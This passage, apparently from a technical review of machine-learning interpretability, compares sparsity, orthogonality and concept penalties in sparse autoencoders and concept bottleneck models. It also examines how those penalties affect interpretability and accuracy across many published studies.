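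h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec.

The entries of h are the concept activations, and most are zero. Column i of W_dec is the direction that concept i adds to the reconstruction x̂. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) train autoencoders with 65,536 concepts, of which 25 to 130 are active for an average token.

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(h), where S is a sparsity penalty. Without this penalty, the network could copy x without finding anything meaningful, because it has far more concepts than dimensions. S was originally the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute activations. TopK autoencoders instead keep the K largest activations and set the others to zero. BatchTopK autoencoders keep an average of K activations per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more concepts than others.

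"Accuracy" here means how well a sparse autoencoder preserves the layer's output, since it has no labels to predict. Explained variance measures how closely x̂ matches x. A stricter test is to replace x with x̂ in the language model and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. With about 70 active concepts per token, Gemma's loss rose from 2.453 to 2.531 with BatchTopK and to 2.656 with the L1 penalty.

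Benchmarks often rescale this kind of result so that a KL score of 1 means the model's predictions are unchanged, and 0 means they are as far off as when the layer's output is set to zero. Zeroing the output does so much damage that ordinary autoencoders score above 0.95, so small differences near the top of the scale matter.

### Faults that sparsity rewards

Researchers have found three recurring faults in these concepts:

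- In feature splitting, one concept breaks into narrower ones, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra" and "geometry".
- In feature absorption, a general concept fails to activate where a specific one has taken over its role. A concept for "starts with S" may respond to every such word except "short".
- In feature composition, independent concepts such as "red" and "square" merge into "red square".

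*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the language model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" by perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the token "short" has the vector (1, 1). Using both concepts gives an L1 penalty of 2 and takes up two of the K places in a TopK autoencoder. If the autoencoder changes the second concept's direction to (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the token equally well from that concept alone, with an activation, and therefore an L1 penalty, of 1.41. But "starts with S" is then inactive on a word that starts with S.

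First letters also provide the standard test, because every word's first letter is known. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes how researchers select the concepts that best detect a letter and count how often these miss words that begin with it. To measure splitting, they check whether adding another concept raises the F1 score for detecting the letter by more than 0.03.

### Orthogonality penalties

In the example, the tilted concept has a cosine of 0.71 with "starts with S", whereas the original directions have a cosine of 0. An orthogonality penalty can therefore discourage the tilt. But an average over all pairs, which let near-duplicates through among Yeh and colleagues' 70 concepts, would be far less sensitive to one bad pair among 65,536. Korznikov and colleagues compare each concept only with its nearest neighbour:

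L_orth = average over concepts i of (maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ))²,

where wᵢ is the direction of concept i. To save computation, they randomly divide the concepts into eight groups at each step and search for neighbours only within a group. Over many steps, any two similar concepts will repeatedly fall into the same group.

With 70 active concepts, the penalty reduced absorption by 65%. It raised the language model's loss only from 2.5312 to 2.5319, about 1% of the increase the autoencoder had already caused. In a later layer of Gemma, explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.836. Computing the penalty at every fifth step made training take 11% longer, or 4% longer with smaller groups.

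Jin and colleagues add the size of the activations to the penalty. Let Zᵢ be the list of concept i's activations over a batch, let j be its nearest neighbour and let ρ be the cosine between them, set to zero if negative. Their penalty averages

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

over the concepts. Suppose a batch has ten words that start with S, one of which is "short". If "starts with S" responds to all ten, the bracket is √10 + 1 = 4.16. If the other concept absorbs "short", it is √9 + √2 = 4.41. The L1 penalty has the opposite preference, falling from 11 to 10.41.

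In this example, however, most of the effect comes from ρ², which rises from 0 to 0.5. Minimising the bracket alone would also leave some absorption in place because, according to Jin and colleagues' formula, the bracket is lowest here when a quarter of the "starts with S" signal has moved to the other concept.

The comparison used five training runs per method, with 100 active concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders, which do not penalise similarity, train nested subsets of the concepts to each reconstruct x, so that general concepts form in the smaller subsets.

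| Autoencoder | KL score | Mean similarity to nearest concept | Absorption | Concepts needed per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.191 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.036 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.066 | 1.04 |

The fall in absorption is the best evidence that the two penalties work. The similarity column measures nearly the same quantity that OrtSAE minimises, so a low value mainly shows that training succeeded. Splitting was rare to begin with, since a score of 1.04 means that only one of the 26 letters needed a second concept. C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE on average, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and Matryoshka had less than either. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model, absorption was below 1% even without a penalty.

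OrtSAE also leaves more concepts unused, which the loss figures don't show. In Jin and colleagues' test, 4.6% of its concepts, or about 3,000, never became active, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK and 0.9% for C²R. The researchers suggest that uniform pressure from the penalty can push rare or newly formed concepts away from useful directions. The effect may depend on the form of the penalty, since *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that making one concept's encoder vector perpendicular to another's decoder vector greatly reduced the number of unused concepts.

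Removing the factor ρ² from C²R, so that it no longer singled out similar concepts, lowered the KL score to 0.844 but raised the autoencoder's interpretability score from 0.924 to 0.987. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a concept's activations from a short description of it. An autoencoder can therefore score well on individual concepts while representing the layer as a whole poorly.

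Better separation seems to help with editing. One benchmark tests this by zeroing selected concepts to remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. On Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE scored 0.151 and BatchTopK 0.103, but Matryoshka scored higher than both, at 0.191.

Perpendicular concepts can still be mixtures, like the principal components of the synthetic shapes. *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore penalises a concept when a second autoencoder can reconstruct its direction from a few simpler parts.

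### Agreement between random seeds

If concepts are identifiable, training again from another random seed should recover the same ones, though possibly in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two TopK autoencoders from different seeds on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 concepts and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

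An algorithm paired the concepts to make their total similarity as high as possible. A concept counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the concepts were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 concepts on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

Concepts shared between runs were easier to describe on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had a clear meaning. For example, one run had a concept for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of a run's concepts appeared in none of the others, so a single autoencoder misses many recognisable concepts.

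Agreement rose with longer training and fell with more concepts or more active concepts per token. It was also higher for autoencoders with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders with the same sparsity. But reproducible concepts are not necessarily better. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Gemma, the L1 autoencoder distorted the language model's predictions more than BatchTopK did, and its absorption rate was higher (0.371 against 0.220).

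Researchers disagree about whether a complete list of concepts exists. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that autoencoders recover one. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* gives more reason for optimism, reporting that bigger autoencoders recovered a growing set of stable concepts in two large embedding models. The two positions are partly compatible, since a stable core can coexist with many concepts that depend on the random seed.

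Jin and colleagues' narrow confidence intervals for orthogonality penalties show that the five runs had similar scores, but runs with equal scores can still learn different concepts.

### Training autoencoders to agree

A more direct approach is to penalise disagreement. Paulo and Belrose mention earlier work by Marks and colleagues, who improved TopK autoencoders by training two from different seeds and forcing them to align. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, study penalties of this kind for autoencoders trained on different networks. If E and D are an autoencoder's encoder and decoder, and networks A and B process the same input as x_A and x_B, the two main losses are

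- translation: ‖D_B(E_A(x_A)) − x_B‖²,
- concept consistency: ‖E_A(x_A) − E_B(x_B)‖².

The translation loss is low when B's decoder can turn A's concept activations into B's representation, and the consistency loss is low when the same concepts are active in both A and B. Suppose the direction for "yellow head" is the sum of those for "yellow" and "head". If A activates the two separate concepts and B activates the combined one, B's decoder produces the same vector from either set of activations, so translation is perfect even though the active concepts differ.

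The framework also has a distributional version of each loss, which compares the distribution of values instead of matching them input by input. These versions don't need paired inputs, but they can't detect every mismatch, because swapping two equally common concepts can leave the distribution unchanged.

Dhimoila and colleagues tested the losses on three image encoders. The scores measure how well concepts learned on one network work on another, for example to detect or erase a piece of information.

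| Losses added to reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.728 | 0.217 |
| Consistency | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.619 |
| Distributional versions of both | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| Distributional versions, with the paired losses on 1% of the data | 0.732 | 0.795 |

Each loss mostly improves only what it measures, so a method that needs both properties needs a loss for each. A small amount of paired data makes the distributional losses useful. The quality of the individual concepts stayed about the same. In a separate study, people were more likely to recognise matching concepts that scored well for alignment on the benchmark.

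The main results concern different vision models, but the losses would be easy to apply to two autoencoders for one language model, since every token provides a matched pair. Even if the two autoencoders learned the same concepts, those concepts would not necessarily be identifiable, because another two trained together from other seeds may settle on a different set. Showing that the penalty determines the concepts would require comparing separately trained pairs.

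### Concept layers in a text classifier

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches concept layers to a language model and trains them together as a classifier, whereas sparse autoencoders describe a model that has already been trained. For emotion classification, the paper adds a small module to each of RoBERTa's 12 layers. Each module turns every token's vector into 56 concept activations and multiplies each activation by a gate between 0 and 1, which can switch the concept off for that token. A weighted average over the tokens then gives one activation for each concept in each layer, 672 in all.

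For each label, the classifier learns a weight for each layer and computes the score from the weighted concepts. The prediction therefore depends only on the concepts, but the original vectors still pass unchanged from one RoBERTa layer to the next.

No annotations define the concepts, so six penalties shape them:

- Activation sparsity is the average absolute activation.
- Exclusivity is the entropy of the activations' shares. Activations of (4, 4) and (7, 1) have the same total, but their entropies are 0.69 and 0.38.
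- Gate sparsity is the average value of the gates.
- Orthogonality is the average squared correlation between different concepts' activations over a batch.
- Token coherence groups tokens by their strongest concept and penalises their distance from the group's average.
- Usage diversity discourages the model from relying on the same few concepts for many examples.

Usage diversity has three parts. Let uᵢ be the list of each concept's share of the total activation in example i. The first part penalises a label if the average of its examples' lists is too concentrated on a few concepts. The second adds max(0, cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) − m)² for pairs of examples with the same label, where m is a margin. The third does the same for the average lists of different labels.

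The comparison within a label works against BotCL's contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. Suppose two comments labelled "remorse" both say "I'm sorry", and the model relies only on an apology concept for both. Their cosine similarity is 1, so with a margin of 0.35 the pair adds (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42 to the loss, even though the model has treated the comments consistently.

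Ranjbar and colleagues tested the penalties on GoEmotions, a set of short comments with 28 emotion labels, using five random seeds for each version. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all labels, with rare and common labels given equal weight. The next column gives the share of total activation in the ten strongest concepts, and redundancy is the average absolute correlation between concepts.

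| Penalties | Macro-F1 (± standard deviation) | Share of top ten concepts | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 ± 0.015 | 0.068 | 0.250 |
| All except usage diversity (final choice) | 0.453 ± 0.012 | 0.130 | 0.208 |
| All six | 0.442 ± 0.013 | 0.162 | 0.202 |
| Final choice without activation sparsity | 0.455 ± 0.009 | 0.076 | 0.228 |
| Final choice without exclusivity | 0.462 ± 0.012 | 0.120 | 0.214 |
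| Final choice without orthogonality | 0.455 ± 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.220 |
| Final choice without token coherence | 0.458 ± 0.011 | 0.130 | 0.208 |
| Final choice without gate sparsity | 0.455 ± 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.210 |

The activation sparsity penalty has by far the largest effect. Without it, most of the concentration disappears, and redundancy rises more than it does without the orthogonality penalty. The token coherence and gate sparsity penalties make almost no difference to either measure, though neither measure directly tests whether a concept responds to similar tokens. Macro-F1 always stays within one standard deviation of the final choice's score.

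Usage diversity made the concepts more concentrated and slightly less redundant, but it reduced another accuracy measure, the average area under the precision–recall curve, from 0.429 to 0.410. Ranjbar and colleagues left this penalty out because different emotions often share the same evidence. Their examples support this explanation: a concept named "Apology And Negative Emotion" ranks highly for both remorse and disgust, and "Positive Emotions" ranks highly for both amusement and optimism. A penalty that pushes labels towards separate concepts would discourage this sharing.

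They also left the penalty out when Qwen, a text-generating model, had to fill in a missing verb, because choosing among all the words in its vocabulary requires evidence from many concepts. They kept it for AG News, which has four clearly separated news topics. For toxic comments, they kept only the comparison within labels, to stop the model from using the same few concepts for every positive example. They published the detailed loss ablations for GoEmotions, so there is less evidence that the penalty helps on the tasks where they used it.

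The concept layers lower accuracy, and the penalties have a smaller effect. In the main GoEmotions comparison, ordinary RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.459 for the penalised concept model and 0.451 for the same model without penalties. The loss was greatest for emotions with fewer than 100 test examples. Training RoBERTa on the task first, then freezing it and adding the concept layers, raised the score to 0.509.

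On AG News, the model's accuracy was 94.4% with penalties and 94.1% without them, compared with 94.8% for RoBERTa. With Qwen, the concept layers lowered the share of verbs predicted correctly from 52.7% to 50.8%.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the classifier uses the concepts by zeroing the ten concepts that most supported a label. On GoEmotions, this lowered the label's probability by 0.28, compared with 0.001 for ten random concepts. In the model without penalties, the probability fell by 0.37, so a large effect does not require well-separated concepts. On AG News, however, the penalties increased the difference between the effects of removing the chosen concepts and removing random ones from 0.05 to 0.40.

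### Concepts built into a vision model

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to images, but inserts a sparse (TopK) autoencoder between two layers of the classifier. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, x̂, so any information it loses is unavailable to them, and this loss directly affects task accuracy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe FaCT's accuracy on ImageNet as competitive.

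The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and respond most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the weights. For any one image, these layers act as a linear function, so each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions, and each concept activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one example, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

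FaCT has no consistency penalty, so its concepts show what sparsity and the architecture can achieve without one. To measure consistency, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2, a separate image encoder. For each image, they average DINOv2's features over the pixels, weighted by how much each pixel contributes to the concept. They then compare these averages across pairs of images using cosine similarity, giving more weight to images that activate the concept strongly. They subtract the score of a concept with random pixel weights, because concepts tied to one class would otherwise look consistent just because their images are similar.

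By this measure, FaCT's concepts were more consistent than those of earlier methods, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. The measure can be applied to concepts that annotators never labelled, such as a ship's mast or the white stripe on a dog's face. But it depends on what DINOv2 represents as similar, so it could be misleading for a concept based on a distinction that DINOv2 does not capture.

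## How much accuracy do the penalties cost?

A model that minimises the label loss plus a penalty cannot have a lower label loss on the training data than one that minimises the label loss alone. On new data, penalties raise accuracy in some published results and lower it in others, and most of the changes are smaller than two percentage points.

### Training loss and test accuracy

Let T(θ) be the task loss on the training data for a network with weights θ, and let P(θ) be the penalty. Suppose θ₁ minimises T + λ₁P and θ₂ minimises T + λ₂P, where 0 ≤ λ₁ < λ₂. Each is the best choice at its own penalty strength, so

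T(θ₁) + λ₁P(θ₁) ≤ T(θ₂) + λ₁P(θ₂),

T(θ₂) + λ₂P(θ₂) ≤ T(θ₁) + λ₂P(θ₁).

Adding the two lines cancels the task losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)P(θ₂) ≤ (λ₂ − λ₁)P(θ₁), so P(θ₂) ≤ P(θ₁). The upper line then gives T(θ₁) ≤ T(θ₂), so a larger λ can never lower the training task loss.

The lower line also limits how much the penalty can raise the rest of the loss, because it rearranges to T(θ₂) − T(θ₁) ≤ λ₂[P(θ₁) − P(θ₂)]. For example, adding BotCL's weak consistency term can raise the rest of the loss by at most 0.02 at exact minima.

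The proof applies to a single network with the same data and the same penalty, so it doesn't cover comparisons between architectures. Real training also stops short of the exact minimum, and a penalty may happen to lead it to a better solution. Finally, the loss can rise without accuracy falling, because a network can become less confident in its correct answers without getting any of them wrong.

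Test accuracy can rise because the closest fit to the training data is partly a fit to noise. Take a model with a single weight w whose correct value is 1. Training minimises the mean squared distance between w and some noisy measurements of it, plus λw², and the minimum is the average measurement divided by 1 + λ. If that average has variance v, the expected squared error of w is

(v + λ²)/(1 + λ)².

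With few measurements, say v = 1, the error falls from 1 without a penalty to 0.5 at λ = 1, then rises to 0.68 at λ = 4. With four times as many measurements, v is 0.25, and a penalty of λ = 1 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.31. A concept penalty may similarly help when data are scarce, provided it pushes the network towards something that also holds for new images.

### Penalties on ordinary image classifiers

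In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) apply penalties to image classifiers that have no concept bottleneck. Before training, they divide the filters of each layer into equal groups. Three penalty terms then push each group towards a single concept, without concept labels.

- The group activation loss makes filters in the same group respond in the same places. If ψ₁ and ψ₂ are two filters' activation maps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, their distance is 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖/(‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖), where ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. Two filters that are each fully active in four cells, three of them shared, have a distance of 2 × 2/(4 + 4 + 2) = 0.4.
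- The spatial loss is the average distance of a filter's activation from its own centre, so it favours compact regions.
- The block norm replaces ordinary weight decay and adds up the norms of the groups' weights. Since it doesn't square the norms, its pull on a group stays equally strong as the group shrinks, and unneeded groups can fade out.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The detector counts use the method of Bau and colleagues. Each count is the number of different visual concepts that individual filters detect, summed over the layers examined.

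| Dataset and network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, concept groups | Detectors, standard | Detectors, concept groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 51.14 | 50.46 | 130 | 185 |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 51.32 | 50.46 | 148 | 166 |
| Places365, VGG16 | 54.91 | 54.91 | 315 | 332 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.30 | 55.09 | 136 | 141 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 71.79 | 70.55 | 259 | 266 |

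Varshneya and colleagues write that accuracy falls by less than one per cent in each case, but both ImageNet networks, which also gain the fewest detectors, lose more than 1.2 points. On Places365, the block norm alone accounts for 43 of the 55 detectors AlexNet gains, but the researchers report no accuracy for the version with only the block norm. They trained the penalised networks themselves and took the standard ones pre-trained from public repositories, so some of the difference could come from the training schedule.

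A test on synthetic images of two coloured shapes suggests that such penalties are most useful when the labels give little detail. The network learned nearly all the concepts with or without penalties when the label named both colours and both shapes. When the label recorded only whether a square was present, the later layer detected 10 of the 15 possible concepts with ordinary weight decay and 14 with all three terms.

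Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, report a gain in accuracy instead. Their method first gives each neuron a position in CLIP's text space, by averaging the vectors of many concept words with most weight on the words the neuron matches best. If u_j is the position of neuron j and f(a) is the vector of word a, the penalty is

the average over all words a of minⱼ ‖uⱼ − f(a)‖.

The "diversity penalty" actually rewards coverage. It is low when every word has at least one neuron nearby, even if the remaining neurons duplicate one another.

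Training used 1,000 images from each of the 365 classes of Places365, with a penalty strength of 1. With the penalty, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 47.48% to 48.33%, where the spread between runs was about 0.1 points. ResNet-50's rose from 49.12% to 49.32%, well within the standard network's spread of 0.44 points. The number of neurons with a recognisable concept rose from 106 to 148 in ResNet-18 but fell from 544 to 361 in ResNet-50, even though the value of the penalty decreased in both. The penalty also adds information from CLIP that the standard networks lack, which may explain the accuracy gain just as well as reduced overfitting does.

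### Heavier concept losses in bottleneck models

Two studies from 2026 found that a bottleneck model became more accurate when the concept loss had more weight. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polyp classification*, sort colonoscopy images into three types of polyp using 62 clinical concepts, such as "pale whitish surface". The concept labels came from BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on medical literature, rather than from doctors. BiomedCLIP scored each image for each concept, and the penalty is the squared difference between these scores and the network's activations.

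| Penalty strength λ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 92.90 | 92.90 | 93.99 | 93.80 | 94.20 | 94.39 |

The trend is upward, but the standard deviation across the five folds is about 2 points at every setting. The dataset has only 508 images, so the corresponding rise in accuracy, from 92.72% to 94.29%, means about eight more images were classified correctly. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the F1 score rose by 0.3 points.

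The paper's headline score of 95.20 comes from a run with different training settings. An ordinary network with the same backbone matched it, scoring 94.97 (p = 0.835), and the two differ in accuracy by about one image. Ji and colleagues suggest that the concept loss reduces overfitting but acknowledge that their experiments don't establish this. Comparing training and test loss at each λ would test it directly. They had no patient identifiers, so images of the same polyp could appear in both training and test data, which would make overfitting harder to see.

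Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a concept layer to each of CLIP's two encoders. One turns a photograph into concept activations and the other does the same for a class name. In the main classification tests, a class's score is the sum of the five largest products of matching activations. The loss is

(1 − λ)L_concept + λL_task,

so here λ multiplies the task loss. At the chosen value of 0.2, the concept loss has four times the weight of the task loss. Including the concept loss gave higher accuracy than training on the task loss alone, though Shi and colleagues do not claim that accuracy climbs steadily with its weight. They think that concepts provide richer information than class labels do.

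Part of that information is the class itself, because the object detector that supplied the concept labels searched each photograph only for concepts that a language model had listed for its class. All other concepts counted as absent. Leaving those other concepts out of the loss changed ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points, so this class information may matter little when the network also trains on the classes.

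Even when the concept loss helps, the bottleneck still lowers accuracy. Compared with a linear classifier on CLIP's features, the model loses 3.9 points on average over seven datasets, from 0.5 on CIFAR-10 to 9.5 on CUB. The number of concepts affects accuracy much more than any penalty in this literature. On ImageNet, accuracy was 69.3% with 500 well-chosen concepts, 77.5% with 1,000 and 81.7% with all 4,751. On CUB, it was 38.6% with 50 concepts and 76.5% with all 370.

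Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, combine concept annotations with a penalty on groups of filters. For each group, they divide the similarity of its filters to one another by their similarity to all other filters, and the loss falls as this ratio rises. Task accuracy rose from 65.3% to 68.7% on CUB, from 51.2% to 53.2% on CelebA and from 75.4% to 75.9% on Animals with Attributes 2. Concept accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. When they blacked out the backgrounds of the test photographs, the penalised model also lost a smaller share of its accuracy on all three datasets. That would fit the idea that the penalty raises accuracy by making the model rely less on chance features of the training images, but every figure comes from a single training run.

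### A vector for each concept

Another way to recover accuracy is to change what the classifier receives. In a concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors for each concept, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent, along with a probability p that it is present. The linear classifier receives the mixture

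pc⁺ + (1 − p)c⁻.

If c⁺ = (2, 1), c⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.9, the mixture is (1.8, 0.8). A user who knows the concept is present sets p to 1, and the classifier receives (2, 1). Training replaces p with the true value a quarter of the time to prepare the model for such corrections.

The largest improvement over a bottleneck with one number per concept was 45%, on a synthetic task whose annotated concepts don't determine the label. On CelebA, the model was also 5% more accurate than a network of the same capacity trained without concepts. The CelebA task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight facial attributes, but only six of the attributes serve as concepts. Six yes-or-no concepts have 64 combinations, each of which leaves four possible classes. If the two missing attributes were evenly split and unrelated to the other attributes, a model given only the correct concept values would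 predict the right class a quarter of the time.

Any accuracy the model gains beyond that limit must come from details in the vectors, which is leakage as defined in the section on hidden label information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that the vectors are interpretable. In one test, they trained on a random quarter of the CUB attributes and predicted the other three quarters from the bottleneck with 94.3% accuracy. A hybrid model with the same capacity in unlabelled activations reached 91.8%. The result shows that the vectors are rich in visual information, but also that they carry information about attributes they aren't named for, some of it no doubt because attributes are correlated.

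In an independent comparison by Huang, Lai and Yue, concept embedding models were 3.5 points more accurate than an ordinary bottleneck on CUB and 2 points more accurate on each of the other two datasets. On two of the three datasets, the filters that supported any one concept were more scattered across groups in the embedding models than in the ordinary bottleneck.

A penalty can also be applied to the use of a sidechannel, a path that carries information to the classifier alongside the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) reports that models trained only for accuracy use the sidechannel heavily. With the penalty, people can choose how much accuracy to give up for predictions that rest on the concepts. When the concept set is sufficient for the task, an expressive classifier can reach high accuracy without the sidechannel,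 so the penalty need not reduce accuracy much.

### Many models with the same accuracy

A penalty does not reduce accuracy if one of the networks that minimise the task loss also has the lowest possible penalty. In the bird example with the rotated activations, both networks give every species the same score, so a penalty for activations other than 0 and 1 would favour the readable network without changing the scores.

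Whether real tasks leave this much freedom is an empirical matter. The set of models whose loss is within a tolerance ε of a good reference model is known as the Rashomon set. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, search it for bottleneck models that differ as much as possible. They train ten models together on a shared, frozen image encoder, and give each model a small set of weights of its own that adjust the encoder. The objective is

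(largest task loss) + λ(largest concept loss) − α(average diversity).

A model's diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between its concept activations and those of the other nine models on the same image. This penalty separates whole models from one another, but not the concepts within a model.

With ε = 0.03, a model can lose about three points of task and concept accuracy combined. It could lose 1.5 points of each, or all three on the task if its concepts were as accurate as the reference model's. The method found models within this limit on all five datasets. On Animals with Attributes 2 and CIFAR-10, their task accuracy was comparable to or better than that of separately trained networks.

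To see whether the models relied on different concepts, Feng and colleagues took each model's ten most influential concepts and counted the distinct ones across all models. On Animals with Attributes 2, the models drew on 59 of the 85 attributes, compared with 43 for networks trained from different random seeds. On CUB, the counts were 63 and 51. The count includes only models within the tolerance, so a method that produces fewer of them is less likely to score high. One model recognised a beaver mainly by what it lacked, such as stripes and the ability to fly, while another relied on its chewing teeth and small size.

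On images of bobcats and leopards, the average similarity between two models' concept activations was 0.16, compared with 0.85 for different random seeds. Average accuracy rose from 94.2% to 98.2% on bobcats and from 99.6% to 99.9% on leopards. A similarity of 0.16 is surprisingly low for models that should largely agree on which concepts are present, but cosine similarity also depends on the size of the activations, which may explain it. For example, the lists (5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, 5, −0.5) both mark the first two concepts as present and the third as absent, but their cosine similarity is only 0.21. If this is the explanation, the experiment shows that a classifier can weigh the same annotated concepts in many equally accurate ways. It is weaker evidence that quite different sets of discovered concepts would do equally well.

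### The results side by side

The table collects results from all the literature covered so far. Changes are in percentage points of task accuracy unless the row lists another measure. The upper rows compare a model with a version without the penalty, and the last six compare it with a network that doesn't use concepts.

| Penalty or model | Dataset | Change | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
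| Concept groups (Varshneya and colleagues) | Places365 with AlexNet, VGG16 | −0.7, 0.0 | Downloaded network of the same design |
| Concept groups (Varshneya and colleagues) | ImageNet with AlexNet, VGG16 | −1.2, −1.2 | Downloaded network of the same design |
| Word coverage (Khan and colleagues) | Places365 subset with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | +0.9, +0.2 | Same network |
| Filter grouping (Huang, Lai and Yue) | CUB, CelebA, Animals with Attributes 2 | +3.4, +2.0, +0.5 | Same bottleneck |
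| BiomedCLIP concepts (Ji and colleagues) | Polyps | +1.5 (macro-F1) | Same bottleneck at λ = 0 |
| Information bottleneck, IB_B (Galliamov and colleagues) | CUB, Animals with Attributes 2, aPY | +1.9, +0.2, +5.3 | Bottleneck without the penalty or its noisy layer |
| Leakage loss (Moreau and colleagues) | News articles | −0.2 | Same bottleneck |
| Consistency, distinctness (Sun and colleagues) | Seven text datasets | +0.6, +0.5 | Same network without that one term |
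| Overlap, diversity (Antognini and Faltings) | Beer reviews | −1.4, −1.2 | Same network without that one term |
| Concept orthogonal loss (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou) | CUB, Animals with Attributes 2, TIL | +0.5, +0.4, +0.8 | Same bottleneck |
| Gradient penalty (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola) | MNIST | −0.4 at most | Same network at λ = 0 |
| Grounding and contrastive losses (Sinha and colleagues) | New domains: digits, VisDA, DomainNet, Office-Home | +9.6, +3.5, +2.4, +1.2 | Same network |
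| LCRReg (Corbetta and colleagues) | APTOS, five other retinal collections | −2.1, +1.1 (balanced accuracy) | Same network |
| Region penalties (Yan and colleagues) | Pascal-Part, CUB | −0.2, −0.2 | Same bottleneck |
| BotCL (Wang and colleagues) | CUB, ImageNet, MNIST | +0.9, +0.9, −0.8 | Plain network |
| Polyp bottleneck (Ji and colleagues) | Polyps | +0.2 (macro-F1) | Plain network |
| Concept embedding model (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues) | CelebA | +5 | Network without concepts |
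| LCBM (De Santis and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, CUB | −1.6, −7.4 | Plain network |
| Multimodal bottleneck (Shi and colleagues) | Seven datasets | −3.9 on average | Linear classifier on CLIP |
| Gated concept layers (Ranjbar and colleagues) | GoEmotions | −6.4 (macro-F1) | RoBERTa |

The bottleneck usually lowers accuracy more than the penalties do. On GoEmotions, for example, adding the concept layers to RoBERTa lowered macro-F1 by 7.2 points, and adding the penalties then raised it by 0.8. Penalties help most on images from a new domain, where an unpenalised network is weakest, and on aPY, where Galliamov and colleagues report that the penalised bottleneck outperformed their network without concepts.

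The rows are hard to compare because the baselines differ from each other by more than most penalties change accuracy. On CUB, an ordinary, jointly trained bottleneck scores 80.1% in Koh and colleagues' paper, 70.8% in Galliamov and colleagues' paper and 65.3% in Huang, Lai and Yue's paper, which uses the small ResNet-18 backbone. Huang, Lai and Yue's penalised model scores 68.7%, still far below Koh and colleagues' unpenalised model. A penalty that corrects a weakness of a small or badly tuned network may not help a better network that lacks that weakness.

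Several penalties were also introduced together with a new architecture. The information-bottleneck penalty, for example, needs a noisy concept layer, and no experiment separates the penalty's effect on accuracy from the layer's. The most informative rows are those of Sun and colleagues, Antognini and Faltings, and Yan and colleagues, who removed the penalties and kept everything else the same.

Some of the changes in the table could also be due to chance. CUB has 5,794 test images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If two equally good networks made independent errors, their accuracies would differ by more than 1.5 points about once in twenty comparisons. Networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes chance differences smaller, but random variation between training runs adds to them. Many of the changes are below one point, and some are based on a single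 run.

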